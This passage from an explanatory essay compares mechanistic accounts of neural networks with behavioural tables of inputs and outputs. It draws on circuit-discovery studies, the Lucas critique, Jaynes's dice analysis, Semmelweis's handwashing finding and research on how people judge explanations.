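The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced these numbers, but only up to four functions. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

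Many of these circuits may differ only in minor connections, so the counts probably exaggerate the disagreement. But the two formulas have different intermediate steps, and the tests, which were far stricter than comparing outputs, could not distinguish between them. A table of outputs contains no information about the neurons, so it leaves even more possibilities open.

Later studies of language models differ on how much this matters. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five models for the simple task of continuing a sequence that had appeared earlier in the text. They used common words to find some circuits and rare words to find others. The circuits had different connections, but those found with rare words also worked for common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core that most of the circuits shared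 achieved at least 99% of their performance. They conclude that the circuits were different samples of one computation.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also trained small networks to follow two separate rules, to check that their tests could detect a real difference, and the tests distinguished the two. This makes their negative result more convincing. But that result only concerns whether different circuits do the same thing, so it does not show which algorithm they carry out or resolve the problem of the two XOR formulas. They also did not look for differences within individual components. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), which accepts that explanations need not be unique, found that its own circuits were not functionally interchangeable.

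The choice of intervention adds to the uncertainty. In a separate experiment, Yavuz gave a model questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. Replacing the selected neurons' values with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because the values were nearly the same for every question. The model's preference depended on these neurons being active, but there was no sign that they carried information about any particular city. The zeroing test alone had looked like good evidence that they held knowledge about capitals.

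Whether an explanation has to be unique depends on its purpose. Méloux and colleagues suggest that several explanations may be acceptable if each one allows people to predict or control the model. They compare this to classical mechanics, which physicists can formulate in two ways that give identical predictions. The comparison holds only if the explanations of the model also give identical predictions. If two explanations agree on all the tested inputs but not on others, someone who relies on the wrong one may mispredict the model's behavior on those other inputs.

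### When an untabulated factor changes

*Gears vs Behavior* describes a hypothetical switch on top of the gearbox that disconnects the gears. If nobody has ever touched the switch, no number of records of the crank and wheel will reveal it, but someone who can see the gears knows what it will do.

The loan table could have the same gap if the model had a fourth input, such as whether the applicant already had an account with the bank. If everyone in the table had an account, the table would fit both a model that ignores accounts and a model that rejects everyone without one. Averaging over the fourth input would only partly solve the problem. If 5% of the population had no account, the average would barely show their rejections, and it would be badly wrong if the bank started advertising to new customers.

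People can also change their behaviour because of the table. Suppose the bank's records show that borrowers with guarantors repay more often, and it starts requiring guarantors. Applicants might then pay strangers to sign for them. The old repayment rates, though correctly counted, would no longer hold.

Economists know this problem as the Lucas critique, after a 1976 paper by Robert Lucas. Almost a century of data had shown that unemployment was low when inflation was high, so it seemed that a government could keep unemployment low by allowing more inflation. But in the 1970s, many countries had high inflation and high unemployment together. Edmund Phelps and Milton Friedman had predicted this kind of breakdown by modeling how individuals would respond once they expected prices to rise, and more observations from the earlier period would not have helped them do so.

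### The case for tables

Despite these limits, a table can prove an account of a mechanism wrong without anyone seeing the code, because any correct account has to reproduce the table. The loan table rules out every model that ignores guarantors. It also rules out a plain logistic regression, because no change of scale can remove the interaction between debt and guarantor for people without jobs.

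A table combined with other knowledge can also reveal something about a system's inner workings. *Gears vs Behavior* describes how the physicist E. T. Jaynes analysed the astronomer Rudolf Wolf's 20,000 rolls of a pair of dice. The frequencies alone showed only that the dice were unfair. But Jaynes also knew how dice are made, and that the hollowed-out spots make some faces slightly lighter than others. He concluded that one die was slightly shorter between its 3 and 4 faces, which anyone who found the die could check with calipers.

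Sometimes a description of outcomes is enough. A regulator who wants to know whether a model treats two groups equally needs its approval rates, not its internal steps. *Gears vs Behavior* accepts that people can predict very well without knowing the mechanism if they have plenty of data and conditions stay the same. People may also have to act before anyone knows the mechanism. In the 1840s, about 10% of the women who gave birth in one clinic of the Vienna General Hospital died of puerperal fever, compared with less than 4% in another. Women begged to be admitted to the second clinic, and these death rates justified their choice.

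However, the figures did not show what the hospital should change. Ignaz Semmelweis, a doctor there, found that physicians in the first clinic were carrying material from autopsies on their hands, while the midwives in the second clinic were not. Handwashing then reduced infections. Nobody could have predicted this from a table of deaths by clinic, because it had no column for handwashing.

### How people judge explanations

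Vasil and Lombrozo (2022), in *Explanations and Causal Judgments Are Differentially Sensitive to Covariation and Mechanism Information*, use this case to ask whether people distinguish between a cause and an explanation. Their five experiments presented 1,730 participants with unlikely pairs of facts, such as raising twins and noticing an approaching tsunami early. Tables showed how often the two occurred together (their *covariation*). Some participants also read about a possible mechanism: parents of twins get used to spotting small differences, which helps them notice subtle changes in their surroundings.

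Participants rated either how strongly one fact caused another or how well the first fact explained the second, on a scale from 1 to 9. In the second experiment, going from almost no covariation to a perfect match raised the average causal rating from 2.59 to 7.46, but the average explanation rating only from 2.76 to 5.74. Describing the mechanism instead raised explanation ratings more, by about 1.0, compared with about 0.4 for causal ratings. A further experiment also found that describing the mechanism raised explanation ratings more than causal ratings, by 2.1 compared with 1.4. The first experiment found a difference in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant.

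This suggests that a table may convince people that a factor matters but leave them feeling they lack an explanation. Vasil and Lombrozo think people value mechanisms because knowing them helps in new situations. Their last experiment supports this, since information about a mechanism was more useful than covariation for judging distant cases, such as whether experts in forged paintings would also notice a tsunami early.

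Covariation still had a large influence on explanation ratings. In the second experiment, it affected them about three times as much as the mechanism did, although the comparison depends on how strong the researchers made each kind of evidence. Participants had no evidence that the mechanism was real. They read only that the survey's designers had thought it might connect the two facts, yet they rated the explanation higher. People who find an account of a model's workings more satisfying than a table may therefore be responding to a good story, so the account needs to be tested separately.
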